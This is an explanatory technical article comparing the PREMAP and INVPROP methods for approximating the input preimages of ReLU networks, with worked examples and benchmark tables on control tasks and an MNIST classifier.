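With a target of 90%, the loop continues. The two right-hand quarters have equal gaps of about 0.22, and the greedy rule cuts each at x₁ = 0.5. The first cut raises the coverage to 89.7% and the second to 92.2%, so the loop stops after four cuts in total, with five polytopes. The exact preimage consists of only four polytopes, one for each activation pattern. Their borders lie on the diagonals x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = −x₁, where the neurons switch between active and inactive, and cuts parallel to the axes cannot follow these lines.

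### How much the two choices matter

Zhang and colleagues tested each choice separately on five tasks. In one comparison, they kept the greedy rule for inputs but picked regions at random. In the other, they still picked the region with the largest gap but split it along its longest edge. The tasks were parking, VCAS, Cartpole, Lunarlander, in which a controller lands a spacecraft on a pad, and Dubinsrejoin, in which it steers an aircraft back to its leader. The table gives the number of polytopes and, in brackets, the running time in seconds.

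| Task | Random region, greedy input | Largest gap, longest edge | Largest gap, greedy input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 41 (8.7) | 4 (1.0) | 4 (0.7) |
| VCAS | 56 (29.2) | 72 (30.8) | 13 (13.6) |
| Cartpole | 151 (84.6) | 34 (12.3) | 32 (17.2) |
| Lunarlander | 481 (505.7) | 238 (119.7) | 130 (154.9) |
| Dubinsrejoin | 502 (587.9) | 105 (65.9) | 83 (112.0) |

Choosing the region by its gap rather than at random reduced the average number of polytopes by 78.7% and the average time by 75.5%. These figures understate the benefit, because on Dubinsrejoin the random choice reached the iteration limit with 61.8% coverage, short of the 75% target.

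The results for choosing the input to split are less clear. The greedy rule needed 42.2% fewer polytopes than the longest edge on average, but it was slower on all three controllers, by about 30% on average. Dividing the average time by the average number of polytopes gives about 1.1 seconds per polytope for the greedy rule and 0.5 for the longest edge. The greedy rule is worthwhile only if it saves enough cuts to justify the extra time per polytope. It did on VCAS, where the longest edge needed even more polytopes than the greedy rule with random regions. On Cartpole, the greedy rule saved only two polytopes and took 40% longer.

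An approximation with fewer polytopes can be worth a longer computation if it will be used afterwards, because testing whether an input belongs to it may require checking every polytope.

### A score that works when every polytope is empty

In the early iterations, the regions are large and the bounds are loose, so often every candidate polytope is empty. The total volume is then zero whichever input is split, and the greedy rule gives no way to choose between the inputs.

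In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues replace the volume with a smoothed score. It uses the same sigmoid σ as the search for slopes, so near misses count too. If L and R are the two halves and PREMAP draws N points from each, the score of a cut is

(vol(L)/N) × Σⱼ σ(minᵢ g̲ᵢᴸ(xⱼ)) + (vol(R)/N) × Σⱼ σ(minᵢ g̲ᵢᴿ(xⱼ))

The first sum runs over the points in L and uses the linear bounds for L, and the second does the same for R. Zhang and colleagues' formula multiplies both sums by the volume of the undivided region. With N points in each half, this doubles every score but doesn't change the ranking. The formula keeps the exact minimum over the K bounds, since comparing scores doesn't require gradients.

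A small made-up network shows the difference. Let

g(x) = 0.2 − ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x₁)

on the box [−1, 1]². This equals 0.2 − |x₁ − 0.5|, so the preimage of g ≥ 0 is the strip from x₁ = 0.3 to x₁ = 0.7, with area 0.8. The input x₂ has no effect.

On the whole box, the linear bound 0.5x₁ − 0.8 is never above −0.3, so the polytope is empty. Cutting x₂ leaves this bound unchanged in both halves. Cutting x₁ at 0 changes the bound to x₁ − 0.3 on the left and the constant −0.3 on the right, but both polytopes are still empty. The volume rule therefore gives both cuts a score of 0 and may pick the cut on x₂, which does not improve the bound.

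The smoothed score is 1.48 for x₁ and 1.25 for x₂, because the cut on x₁ brings the bounds closer to zero. PREMAP then continues with the right half, which contains the entire preimage. A second cut at x₁ = 0.5 stabilises both neurons, and the two resulting polytopes cover the strip exactly. The longest-edge rule would do worse here, because it would cut x₂ in the right half, which is 1 wide and 2 high.

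The smoothed score distinguishes less clearly between inputs when the polytopes aren't empty. For the first cut in the earlier two-neuron example, it is 2.006 for x₁ and 2.000 for x₂, although the true areas are 2.25 and 2. The order is right, but even with 10,000 points, sampling error could reverse it.

Zhang and colleagues compared the smoothed rule with the volume rule on the Cartpole, Lunarlander and Dubinsrejoin controllers, with the same target coverage. For inner approximations, the smoothed rule needed on average 43.6% fewer polytopes and 51.0% less time. The largest reductions were on Lunarlander, with 80.8% fewer polytopes and 81.2% less time. They attribute the improvement mainly to the early iterations, when the smoothed score can identify a cut that adds no volume yet but moves the bounds towards the preimage.

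The volume rule was 30% slower than the longest-edge rule, so halving the running time would more than make up the difference. This is only indirect evidence that the smoothed rule is faster than the longest-edge rule, because the input boxes for the controllers changed between the two versions.

### When there are hundreds of inputs

Both the greedy rule and its smoothed form build two polytopes for every input before each cut. For cartpole, which has four inputs, they build eight. A classifier for MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, so they build 1,568. With nine output conditions for the ten digits, a single cut requires 14,112 linear bounds.

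A graphics processor can compute many of these bounds in parallel, which keeps the rule practical for small controllers. For MNIST, however, the parallel calculations produce large intermediate arrays, which Zhang and colleagues warn can easily exceed the processor's memory. Running the calculations in smaller groups would avoid this problem but take longer.

Verifiers can compare inputs with less computation. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) replaced splitting the longest edge with "smart branching", which uses a fast method to estimate the output bounds after each possible split. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) argues that neither an input's range nor its gradient is a good measure of how much relaxation error it causes. It instead scores each input by combining its range with its coefficients in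 the bounds for the unstable neurons.

These scores are meant to tighten the output bounds, which may not increase the volume. For each input, smart branching takes the smaller of the two lower bounds after a cut, and it picks the input for which this is largest. In the two-neuron example, suppose the estimates come from interval arithmetic, which tracks only a minimum and a maximum for each neuron. The smaller bound is then −2.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂, so smart branching picks x₂, even though that cut covers less area. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) does use interval arithmetic, but it compares inputs by the larger of the two bounds. This is −0.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂, so it picks x₁.

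Another option is to rank all candidates with a score that is quick to compute, then calculate better bounds only for a shortlist. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this by default, and *Closing the Loop* reports that a short list makes the choice only slightly worse while greatly reducing the computation per step.

Even when choosing the input takes less computation, each cut achieves very little. In a fully connected network, every neuron in the first layer adds up contributions from all 784 pixels, so halving the range of one pixel usually narrows the neuron's range only slightly, and most unstable neurons stay unstable. Cutting every pixel once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ regions, a number with 237 digits. If every pixel may vary by the same amount, all edges have the same length, so picking the longest edge doesn't narrow the choice. For image classifiers, PREMAP therefore cuts along hidden neurons.

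## Splitting on a hidden neuron

Splitting on one pixel helps little with an image classifier, so PREMAP can split on an unstable neuron instead. This divides the region into an active side, where the neuron's input is at least zero, and an inactive side, where the input is negative.

The neuron is linear on each side of the split, so PREMAP can use the exact function instead of the chord and the lower line, which removes the relaxation error at that neuron.

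### The two-neuron example again

The function was

g(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

on the box [−1, 1]², and the single polytope covered 29.1% of the preimage. Suppose PREMAP splits on the first neuron, so the cut runs along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0. The second neuron's input still ranges from −2 to 2 on both sides, so its chord stays the same.

On the active side, the bound is

g(x) ≥ 1.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − ((x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1) = 0.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂

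and the polytope is a triangle with area 0.75. On the inactive side, the first neuron contributes nothing and the bound is 0.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2. It is at least zero where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, which gives an area of 1.75. The total is 2.5, or 72.7% of the preimage.

The active side has the larger gap, 0.75 against about 0.19, so PREMAP refines it next. Splitting it on the second neuron leaves nothing to relax on that side and raises the coverage to 94.5%. A third split does the same on the inactive side, which gives the exact preimage as four polytopes, one for each activation pattern.

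| Number of cuts | Coverage with input splits | Coverage with neuron splits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| 1 | 65.5% | 72.7% |
| 2 | 87.3% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 100% |
| 4 | 92.2% | – |

The neuron splits do better here because they follow the diagonals where the function bends.

### Choosing the neuron that divides the region most evenly

A network with six layers of 100 neurons can have hundreds of unstable neurons, and trying out a split on each would be slow. PREMAP uses a rule that needs no bound calculations. It draws N points from the region C′ and runs the network on them once. This yields the input of every hidden neuron at every point, so PREMAP can count for each neuron how many points make it active (n⁺) and how many make it inactive (n⁻). The estimated difference in volume between the two sides is

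(vol(C′)/N) × |n⁺ − n⁻|

PREMAP splits on the unstable neuron for which this is smallest. Zhang and colleagues justify the rule by the intuition that it produces balanced subregions.

Verifiers usually split the neuron that most improves the bound on the network's worst output. Zhang and colleagues reject this criterion for preimages, as they do when choosing slopes, and the two-neuron example supports them. Before the first cut, the bound −0.5 − x₁ has a minimum of −1.5. After the cut, the bound on the active side still has a minimum of −1.5, at the corner (1, 1). The cut therefore doesn't improve the worst case over both sides, but it increases the covered area from 1 to 2.5.

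The balanced rule has a weakness of its own, since it ignores how strongly a neuron affects the output. Consider a made-up function with one input,

g(x) = 0.5 − 0.1 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.8)

on the interval [−1, 1]. The preimage of g ≥ 0 has length 1.90, of which a single polytope covers 1.11. The first neuron divides the interval into two equal halves, so the balanced rule selects it, but its weight is only 0.1 and the covered length rises just to 1.20. A split on the second neuron, at x = 0.8, would cover almost the whole preimage. PREMAP would make that split next, so here the mistake costs one extra polytope. In a large network there may be many balanced neurons with little influence, and the rule could work through a lot of them first.

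Zhang and colleagues don't test the balanced rule against another way of choosing neurons, so it is unclear how much the rule contributes to their results.

### The border of a deeper neuron

Let h(x) be the input of the neuron on which PREMAP splits. Replacing ReLU(h(x)) with h(x) is exact only where h(x) ≥ 0, and replacing it with 0 is exact only where h(x) ≤ 0. Each polytope therefore needs a constraint that keeps it in the region where its replacement is exact.

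This is easy for a neuron in the first layer, because h is linear in the network's inputs. In the parking task, Zhang and colleagues split the square [0, 1]² on such a neuron. One polytope gets the constraint −0.99x₁ − x₂ + 0.97 ≥ 0, and the other gets the reverse inequality. The first polytope is a triangle that covers about 47% of the square, so the split is nearly even.

For a deeper neuron, h bends wherever an earlier neuron switches between active and inactive. The border h(x) = 0 then usually has corners, and no single linear inequality describes it. The backward pass does, however, provide linear bounds h̲(x) ≤ h(x) ≤ h̄(x) that hold throughout the region. They give two safe constraints:

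- On the active side, require h̲(x) ≥ 0. Then h(x) ≥ h̲(x) ≥ 0.
- On the inactive side, require h̄(x) ≤ 0. Then h(x) ≤ h̄(x) ≤ 0.

Points with h̲(x) < 0 < h̄(x) satisfy neither constraint, so neither polytope covers them. These points form a strip around the border, and looser bounds on h make the strip wider.

In the journal article, Zhang and colleagues instead write that any linear function between the two bounds gives a valid splitting plane, and their printed constraints appear to be h̲(x) ≥ 0 for one side and −h̲(x) ≥ 0 for the other. A shared plane makes the polytopes disjoint and leaves no strip between them, but it doesn't ensure that each polytope stays on its own side of h(x) = 0. With h̲ in both constraints, all points in the active polytope satisfy h(x) ≥ 0, but the inactive polytope can contain points where h̲(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) > 0.

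The effect of such points depends on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. If the coefficient is positive, the method needs a lower bound on the neuron's output, and 0 is a valid lower bound even where the neuron is active. If the coefficient is negative, the method needs an upper bound, and 0 is too low at those points, so the proof that the polytope lies inside the preimage fails.

A made-up network with one neuron in each of two layers shows that this can produce wrong results. On the interval [−1, 1], let

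h(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(x) and g(x) = 0.2 − ReLU(h(x))

The preimage of g ≥ 0 is [0.05, 1]. The lower bound on h is h̲(x) = −0.25 − x/2, which is zero at x = −0.5. The upper bound, with a lower slope of 1, is h̄(x) = 0.25 − x, which is zero at x = 0.25. The polytope for the active side is empty under either version of the constraints. On the inactive side, the bound on g is the constant 0.2, so the polytope contains every point that the side constraint allows.

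| Method | Claimed inner approximation | Length | Inside the preimage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | [0.2, 1] | 0.80 | Yes |
| Split on h, safe constraints | [0.25, 1] | 0.75 | Yes |
| Split on h, shared plane h̲(x) = 0 | [−0.5, 1] | 1.50 | No |

With the shared plane, the set contains the point x = 0, where g is −0.05.

The table also shows that a split with the safe constraints can reduce the coverage, here from 84.2% to 78.9%, because the old polytope covered part of what is now the strip. Zhang and colleagues prove that a split never reduces the volume, leaving aside randomness in the search for slopes. But for neuron splits, their proof assumes the two sides are exactly h(x) ≥ 0 and h(x) < 0, so it doesn't account for a strip.

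Keeping the part of the old polytope that lies in the strip as a third piece would restore the length of 0.80. The bounds from before the split remain valid there because they don't assume that the neuron is active or inactive. Another way to recover the lost volume is to split the earlier neuron first. After a cut at x = 0, h is linear on each side, and a second cut at x = 0.25 gives the exact preimage. The balanced rule chooses this order here because the first neuron divides the interval evenly and the second divides it into pieces of length 1.25 and 0.75, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for other networks.

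A program could also run the network and test the sign of h(x) directly, instead of using a linear constraint. This removes the strip and keeps the set correct, but the pieces are no longer polytopes, so their exact volumes are harder to compute.

### Carrying the split back through the network

Fixing a neuron also makes the region smaller, which could tighten the bounds on all the other neurons. Zhang and colleagues did not use this effect in the first version of PREMAP. One way to use it is to recompute every neuron's range with a linear programming solver, but this takes two solver calls per neuron, or 1,200 calls per region for a network with 600 hidden neurons.

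The journal version uses Lagrange multipliers instead, a technique that it adapts from the verifier α,β-CROWN. A Lagrange multiplier is a weight with which a constraint enters the formula being optimised. Suppose the backward pass has reached the layer of the split neuron and has found a lower bound L(z) on g, where L is linear in the inputs z of the neurons in that layer. Let zⱼ be the input of the split neuron. On the inactive side zⱼ ≤ 0, so for any β ≥ 0

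g ≥ L(z) + βzⱼ

because the added term is never positive there. On the active side the term is −βzⱼ. The backward pass then continues to the network's input as before.

The extra term can help because zⱼ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Adding the term changes the coefficients of those earlier neurons, and if a coefficient shrinks, less of that neuron's relaxation error enters the bound. Each split neuron has its own β for each output condition. PREMAP searches for good values of β and the slopes α together, using the same smoothed volume. With β = 0, the bound is the same as in the first version.

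In the two-neuron example, β brings nothing. The split neuron is in the first layer, so its input x₁ + x₂ is already linear and there is no earlier error to reduce. On the inactive side, the bound becomes

0.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 + β(x₁ + x₂)

Since x₁ + x₂ is negative there, a positive β lowers the bound at every point. With β = 0.5, for example, the area falls from 1.75 to 1.125.

For an example in which β does help, let p = ReLU(x) on the interval [−1, 1], and suppose PREMAP splits on a second-layer neuron with input p − 0.5. Its inactive side is x ≤ 0.5. Suppose that on this side the output condition is 0.6 − p ≥ 0. The chord for p is (x + 1)/2, so without β the bound is 0.1 − x/2, which is at least zero only up to x = 0.2. With β = 1, the bound is

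0.6 − p + (p − 0.5) = 0.1

The neuron p has dropped out, along with its relaxation error, and the bound proves the condition for the whole inactive side.

The safe constraint from the previous subsection would exclude every point that β adds. The upper bound on the split neuron's input is (x + 1)/2 − 0.5 = x/2, so the safe constraint is x ≤ 0. The added points lie between 0.2 and 0.5, and all of them are in the strip.

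This is not a peculiarity of the example. Write g̲(x; β) for the final linear bound on the inactive side. If the earlier neurons keep the same ranges and the same upper and lower lines, then for every x in the region

g̲(x; β) ≤ g̲(x; 0) + βh̄(x)

The inequality holds because bounding a sum in one backward pass is then at least as tight as bounding its parts separately. The expression without β is the sum of the expression with β and −βh, and the lower bound on −βh is −βh̄. A positive β therefore cannot raise the bound where the safe constraint h̄(x) ≤ 0 holds. The same argument applies to the active side. β could still help indirectly, because the search adjusts the slopes at the same time and may find better lines, but it can help directly only in the strip.

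### Noise and patches on handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues tested neuron splitting on an MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 neurons. They used two kinds of input region around a given image, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the first, every pixel may change by at most a fixed amount. In the second, only the pixels in a rectangular patch may change, but they can take any value in the range. The output condition was that the network still recognises the digit, and the target was 75% coverage.

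| Input region | Polytopes without β | Polytopes with β | Coverage without β | Coverage with β | Seconds without β | Seconds with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.06 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Noise 0.07 | 247 | 40 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 130.7 | 29.0 |
| Noise 0.08 | 522 | 290 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 305.9 | 218.5 |
| Noise 0.09 | 733 | 563 | 0.165 | 0.751 | 507.1 | 365.6 |
| 3×3 patch, centre | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
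| 4×4 patch, centre | 678 | 678 | 0.382 | 0.427 | 456.0 | 514.3 |
| 7×7 patch, corner | 7 | 7 | 0.842 | 0.861 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 8×7 patch, corner | 956 | 954 | 0.033 | 0.214 | 488.8 | 676.7 |

The noise results show how much neuron splits can achieve with 784 inputs. Raising the noise from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the box by (7/6)⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵², but with β the number of polytopes rises only from 2 to 40. That number depends on how many neurons are unstable and how much error they cause, rather than on the volume itself.

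Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with α,β-CROWN on noise regions. At noise 0.026, PREMAP covered the whole box and α,β-CROWN verified it. At 0.04, α,β-CROWN could not decide within its 300-second limit, while PREMAP returned two polytopes in 3.0 seconds that covered an estimated 100% of the box. That estimate comes from samples, so it does not prove that every image in the box keeps its label.

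Patches are harder for PREMAP. On the 4×4 patch in the centre, which has only 16 free inputs, it used up its iterations and covered less than half of the preimage. Coverage also falls quickly as a patch grows. A 7×7 patch in the corner needs seven polytopes to pass the target, but with one more line of seven pixels, coverage is only 21.4% after more than 950 polytopes. PREMAP can handle larger patches in the corner than in the centre. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to central pixels having more influence and making more neurons unstable. This is a hypothesis, since they don't report how many neurons were unstable in each case.

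The multipliers β save time on the noise regions because PREMAP reaches the target with fewer cuts. On the two patches where PREMAP missed the target, adding β left the number of cuts about the same and made the runs 13% and 38% longer. For outer approximations, the search left β close to zero, so the results hardly changed.

According to the article's introduction, the multipliers improve precision by up to 58.6%. This figure matches the rise in coverage from 16.5% to 75.1% at noise 0.09, so it is a gain in percentage points. Coverage at that noise level is about four and a half times as high with the multipliers.

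A gain this large is hard to reconcile with the safe constraints, under which β cannot directly raise the bound at any point of a polytope. Better slopes may explain some of the gain, but its size suggests that the measured sets include parts of the strips. If the program assigns sample points to a side by the neuron's actual sign, the coverage figure describes a correct set, though not a union of polytopes. If it uses a shared plane, some of the volume it counts may lie outside the preimage. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can check which constraints it stores. Another check is to run the network on sample points from the finished polytopes. A single wrong label would show that a polytope is not entirely inside the preimage, although no number of correct labels would prove that it is.

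Björklund and colleagues describe PREMAP as limited to fully connected networks of moderate dimension, and the MNIST classifier is of this kind.

### Inputs or neurons for small controllers

For controllers with few inputs, Zhang and colleagues compared both kinds of split on small boxes, again with a target of 75%.

| Task | Polytopes, input splits | Polytopes, neuron splits | Coverage, input splits | Coverage, neuron splits | Seconds, input splits | Seconds, neuron splits |
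|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 3 | 106 | 78.0% | 75.3% | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Lunarlander | 36 | 134 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 35.1 | 14.2 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 2 | 226 | 94.5% | 75.0% | 3.6 | 34.9 |

Input splits need far fewer polytopes than neuron splits on all three tasks. With only four or eight inputs, halving the range of one input narrows the ranges of many neurons and can make several of them stable, whereas a neuron split fixes one neuron at a time.

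Neuron splits are nevertheless faster on Lunarlander, taking about 0.11 seconds per polytope compared with 0.97 for input splits, because the balanced rule builds no trial polytopes. On the other two tasks, input splits save so many cuts that the trial polytopes are worth the time.

Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing by the number of inputs, with input splits for small controllers and neuron splits for images. The 4×4 patch falls between these cases, with twice as many free inputs as Lunarlander but far fewer than a whole image. The experiments used only neuron splits on it.

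## Reaching an inner approximation through INVPROP's outer bounds

INVPROP computes outer approximations, but we can use it to get an inner approximation by applying it to the inputs that violate the output requirement and removing the result from the box. This can help because INVPROP uses the output constraint to narrow the ranges of the neurons, so its bounds can improve without a split.

### Bounding the input rather than the output

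Kotha and colleagues start with a set S of outputs and bound the input, the reverse of what most verifiers do. For a chosen vector c, they want the smallest value of cᵀx among all inputs that the network maps into S:

minimise cᵀx subject to x ∈ C and f(x) ∈ S

If the minimum of cᵀx over the preimage of S is m, the half-space cᵀx ≥ m contains the whole preimage. A lower bound on m is enough, though the half-space is looser if the bound is below m. Intersecting the half-spaces for several choices of c with the box gives a polytope that contains the preimage. For networks with two inputs, Kotha and colleagues used 40 directions, nine degrees apart. With many inputs, they expect the method to work best if it only bounds each input from below and above, which takes 2d half-spaces for d inputs.

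Adding half-spaces cannot make the polytope smaller than the convex hull of the preimage, the smallest convex set that contains the preimage.

### From an exact program to the multiplier γ

Kotha and colleagues write the output set as Hy + d ≤ 0, which has the opposite sign to the conditions in earlier sections. They first express the minimisation as a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record whether each unstable neuron is active or inactive. The program is exact, but solving it is NP-complete.

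INVPROP then drops the whole-number variables, which leaves an ordinary linear program. For a neuron with input v, the output can now be any number that is at least 0, at least v and at most the chord. These three lines form a triangle around the ReLU. A solver can handle one such program, but INVPROP has to narrow the ranges many times, and calling the solver for every neuron is still too slow.

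The last step replaces the linear program with its Lagrangian dual, which uses multipliers in the same way as β in the previous section. The multiplier for the output constraint is γ, with one non-negative entry for each inequality. Consider the expression

cᵀx + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d)

For every input in the preimage of S, the added term is zero or negative, so the minimum of the expression over the whole box is at most m. Because the expression now includes the output constraint, the usual backward pass can bound the expression from below, as if the network had an extra connection from its input straight to its output.

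Every γ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so INVPROP can optimize γ and the lower slopes α with projected gradient steps, as PREMAP does for α. For fixed neuron ranges, the best multipliers give a bound equal to the optimum of the linear program. Setting γ = 0 removes the output constraint and reduces the method to the ordinary bound propagation of Xu and colleagues.

Kotha and colleagues measured the effect of these relaxations on a small classifier with two inputs and an extra output for unfamiliar data. They enclosed the inputs that the network confidently classifies as familiar. The exact program took 1,562 seconds and produced a polytope with 1.47 times the volume of the preimage, leaving a gap because the preimage isn't convex. INVPROP took 3.8 seconds, but its ratio was 4.39. When INVPROP divided the box into four quadrants and enclosed the preimage separately in each, the ratio fell to 1.14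 in 12 seconds.

### Tightening the bounds of all layers repeatedly

INVPROP can minimise or maximise a hidden neuron's input instead of cᵀx. The resulting range only has to hold for inputs in the preimage of S, so it can be much narrower than the range over the whole box.

Kotha and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x between −2 and 2 and computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1). The output set is 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.02. The input box alone limits the first neuron's input to between −2 and 2, and the output set alone limits it to at most 1.02. Together they limit it to between 0 and 0.01, because y is less than 1 when x is negative and equals 2x + 1 otherwise.

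By our own calculation, repeated tightening approaches this range. In the first round, the chords give a lower bound of −1.2, and the lower lines give an upper bound of 0.01. The chords for this narrower range lie much closer to the ReLU, so the next round raises the lower bound to −0.014. Later rounds raise it to −0.004 and then −0.002, approaching 0.

Ordinary bound propagation needs only one pass from the first layer to the last, but an output constraint makes a neuron's range depend on later layers too. INVPROP therefore goes through the layers repeatedly, from the last hidden layer back to the input, until the half-spaces stop improving.

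In one control benchmark, the preimage contains the states that lead to an obstacle. For states ten steps before the obstacle, this repetition narrowed the ranges in one hidden layer by about two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the outer approximation by about four orders of magnitude. INVPROP reached a ratio of 1.46 on this benchmark in 17.9 seconds. ReBreach-LP, an earlier method that does not use the output constraint to narrow the neuron ranges, reached 4,021 in 42.9 seconds.

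### Removing the inputs that violate the requirement

Suppose the requirement consists of K conditions gᵢ(x) ≥ 0. For each condition, we use INVPROP to enclose all inputs in the box with gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 in a polytope Uᵢ. An input in the box that lies outside all K enclosures has gᵢ(x) > 0 for every i, so it is in the preimage. The inner approximation is therefore

C \ (U₁ ∪ … ∪ U_K)

Zhang and colleagues used this construction to compare INVPROP with PREMAP. They point out that the result is the complement of a union of polytopes, not a disjoint union of polytopes. An input belongs to it if the input violates at least one inequality of each enclosure.

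Its volume is also harder to compute. In the parking task, an input that scores lower for lot 1 than for both lot 2 and lot 4 lies in two enclosures, so subtracting the volume of each enclosure from the volume of the box would count their overlap twice. We can instead estimate the remaining volume from samples or cut the remaining set into disjoint polytopes. With K enclosures of m sides each, cutting can produce up to mᴷ pieces, although many may be empty.

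One enclosure is enough if the forbidden outputs form a single polyhedron, as the obstacle in the control benchmark does. Removing the enclosure of the states that lead to the obstacle leaves states that provably avoid it at that step.

### When the detour gives the same polytope

Let g̲(x) = aᵀx + b be the direct lower bound on one condition g, computed with neuron ranges that hold on the whole box. Every violating input satisfies g̲(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ 0, so the half-space g̲(x) ≤ 0 encloses all of them. INVPROP finds this half-space with c = −a and γ = 1, because the backward pass then gives

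−aᵀx + g(x) ≥ −aᵀx + aᵀx + b = b

and hence −aᵀx ≥ b for every violating input. Removing the half-space leaves the points with g̲(x) > 0. If we do this for all K conditions, we get the polytope T from the direct construction without the points where a bound is exactly zero. Such points normally have no volume.

An enclosure with several half-spaces can leave more of the box than one with a single half-space, because each half-space can use different lower slopes. Removing the intersection of the half-spaces leaves the union of the sets that each choice of slopes would certify. Any further gain has to come from narrower neuron ranges, which INVPROP obtains by also using γ in the hidden layers.

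### The two-neuron example without a split

The function was again

g(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

on the box [−1, 1]². We now look for a lower bound on x₁ over the violating inputs, again in a calculation made for this text. With the original neuron ranges, g(x) ≥ −0.5 − x₁, so the expression to minimise is at least

x₁ + γ(−0.5 − x₁) = (1 − γ)x₁ − 0.5γ

With γ = 0, the minimum is −1, which is just the edge of the box. The best choice is γ = 1, which cancels x₁ and gives −0.5. Every violating input therefore has x₁ ≥ −0.5, and removing that region from the box leaves the same quarter that the direct construction gives.

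INVPROP can now use the new bound. If x₁ ≥ t for all violating inputs, the inputs to both neurons range from t − 1 to 2 instead of −2 to 2. The new chords give

g(x) ≥ 1.5 − 4(x₁ − t + 1)/(3 − t)

The multiplier that cancels x₁ is γ = (3 − t)/4, and the next lower bound on x₁ is 0.125 + 0.625t.

| Round | Range of both neuron inputs | γ | Lower bound on x₁ | Remaining area | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
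| 1 | −2 to 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.000 | 29.1% |
| 2 | −1.5 to 2 | 0.875 | −0.1875 | 1.625 | 47.3% |
| 3 | −1.19 to 2 | 0.797 | 0.008 | 2.016 | 58.6% |
| 4 | −0.99 to 2 | 0.748 | 0.130 | 2.260 | 65.7% |
| Limit | −0.67 to 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 | 2.667 | 77.6% |

The limit is 1/3 because 0.125 + 0.625t equals t when t = 1/3. Without any split, the coverage is higher than PREMAP's with one input split (65.5%) or one neuron split (72.7%).

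Neither more rounds nor half-planes in other directions can improve the result. The true minimum of x₁ over the violating inputs is 0.5, at the points (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). The convex hull of the violating inputs is the rectangle with x₁ ≥ 0.5, so a perfect convex enclosure would leave an area of 3, or 87.3% of the preimage. The gap between 77.6% and 87.3% comes from the linear relaxation. The remaining 12.7% of the preimage lies inside that hull, so we can recover it only by splitting.

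The final bound on g, 0.5 − 1.5x₁, doesn't hold on the whole box. At (−1, 1), for example, it equals 2, but g is only 1.5. This is harmless because the proof uses the bound only for violating inputs, and (−1, 1) isn't one of them.

The same fact explains why we cannot improve PREMAP's polytopes by adding the required output g(x) ≥ 0 to the bound calculation. The neuron ranges would then hold only for good inputs. At a bad input, the resulting "lower bound" could be above zero, so the polytope could include that input. To get an inner approximation, we have to assume instead that a condition fails and compute a separate set of neuron ranges for each condition.

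### INVPROP against PREMAP

The published comparisons come from Zhang and colleagues, who also developed PREMAP. For the parking task, they adapted the original INVPROP program by removing enclosures as described above. For the three controllers, they used a later version from the auto-LiRPA software library, which supports both inner and outer approximations and reports a number of polytopes. The table gives their results for inner approximations.

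| Task | Coverage, INVPROP | Coverage, PREMAP | Seconds, INVPROP | Seconds, PREMAP | Polytopes, INVPROP | Polytopes, PREMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (average) | 90.9% | 94.5% | 2.4 | 1.1 | – | 4 |
| Cartpole | 76.0% | 76.6% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 81 | 25 |
| Lunarlander | 75.6% | 75.9% | 325.2 | 8.1 | 256 | 12 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 44.1% | 76.5% | 360.7 | 12.7 | 295 | 20 |

PREMAP stops once it passes its target, so small differences above the target are weak evidence of which method could get tighter. The times and the numbers of polytopes are more informative. On Lunarlander, both methods reached about the same coverage, but INVPROP took 40 times as long. On Dubinsrejoin, INVPROP still covered less than half of the preimage after six minutes.

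INVPROP does better than PREMAP on some outer approximations, for which a ratio closer to 1 is better. On parking, INVPROP averaged a ratio of 1.059 in 0.84 seconds, while PREMAP averaged 1.081 in 1.15 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to INVPROP using output constraints to narrow the neuron ranges. INVPROP took almost three times as long for the inner approximation as for the outer one, which is consistent with needing three separate enclosures per lot.

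On Cartpole, INVPROP's outer approximation was also tighter, with a ratio of 1.119 against PREMAP's 1.242, but it took 225 seconds compared with 5.8 for PREMAP. PREMAP had the tighter outer approximations on Lunarlander (1.247 against 1.378) and Dubinsrejoin (1.232 against 1.876), and it was much faster on both.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing regions and splits well improves the approximation more than tightening neuron ranges alone. The results support this for the two complete programs on these controllers. But the programs differ in both their splits and their bounds, so the comparison doesn't show how much γ would help if both used the same splits.

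### The cost of depth

Kotha and colleagues acknowledge that the time to narrow the ranges in all layers grows with the square of the number of layers. Every layer has its own bounds, and each bound requires a backward pass through the whole network. For the MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, one round involves 1,200 lower and upper bounds on hidden neurons, each with its own α and γ. An inner approximation with nine output conditions would need 10,800 such bounds.

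Both groups contrast this with ordinary bound propagation, which they say takes linear time. That holds if a method keeps the neuron ranges fixed and only improves the final bound. CROWN's full calculation, which includes computing the neuron ranges, already takes time quadratic in depth. INVPROP adds the repeated rounds and a search for multipliers in every layer.

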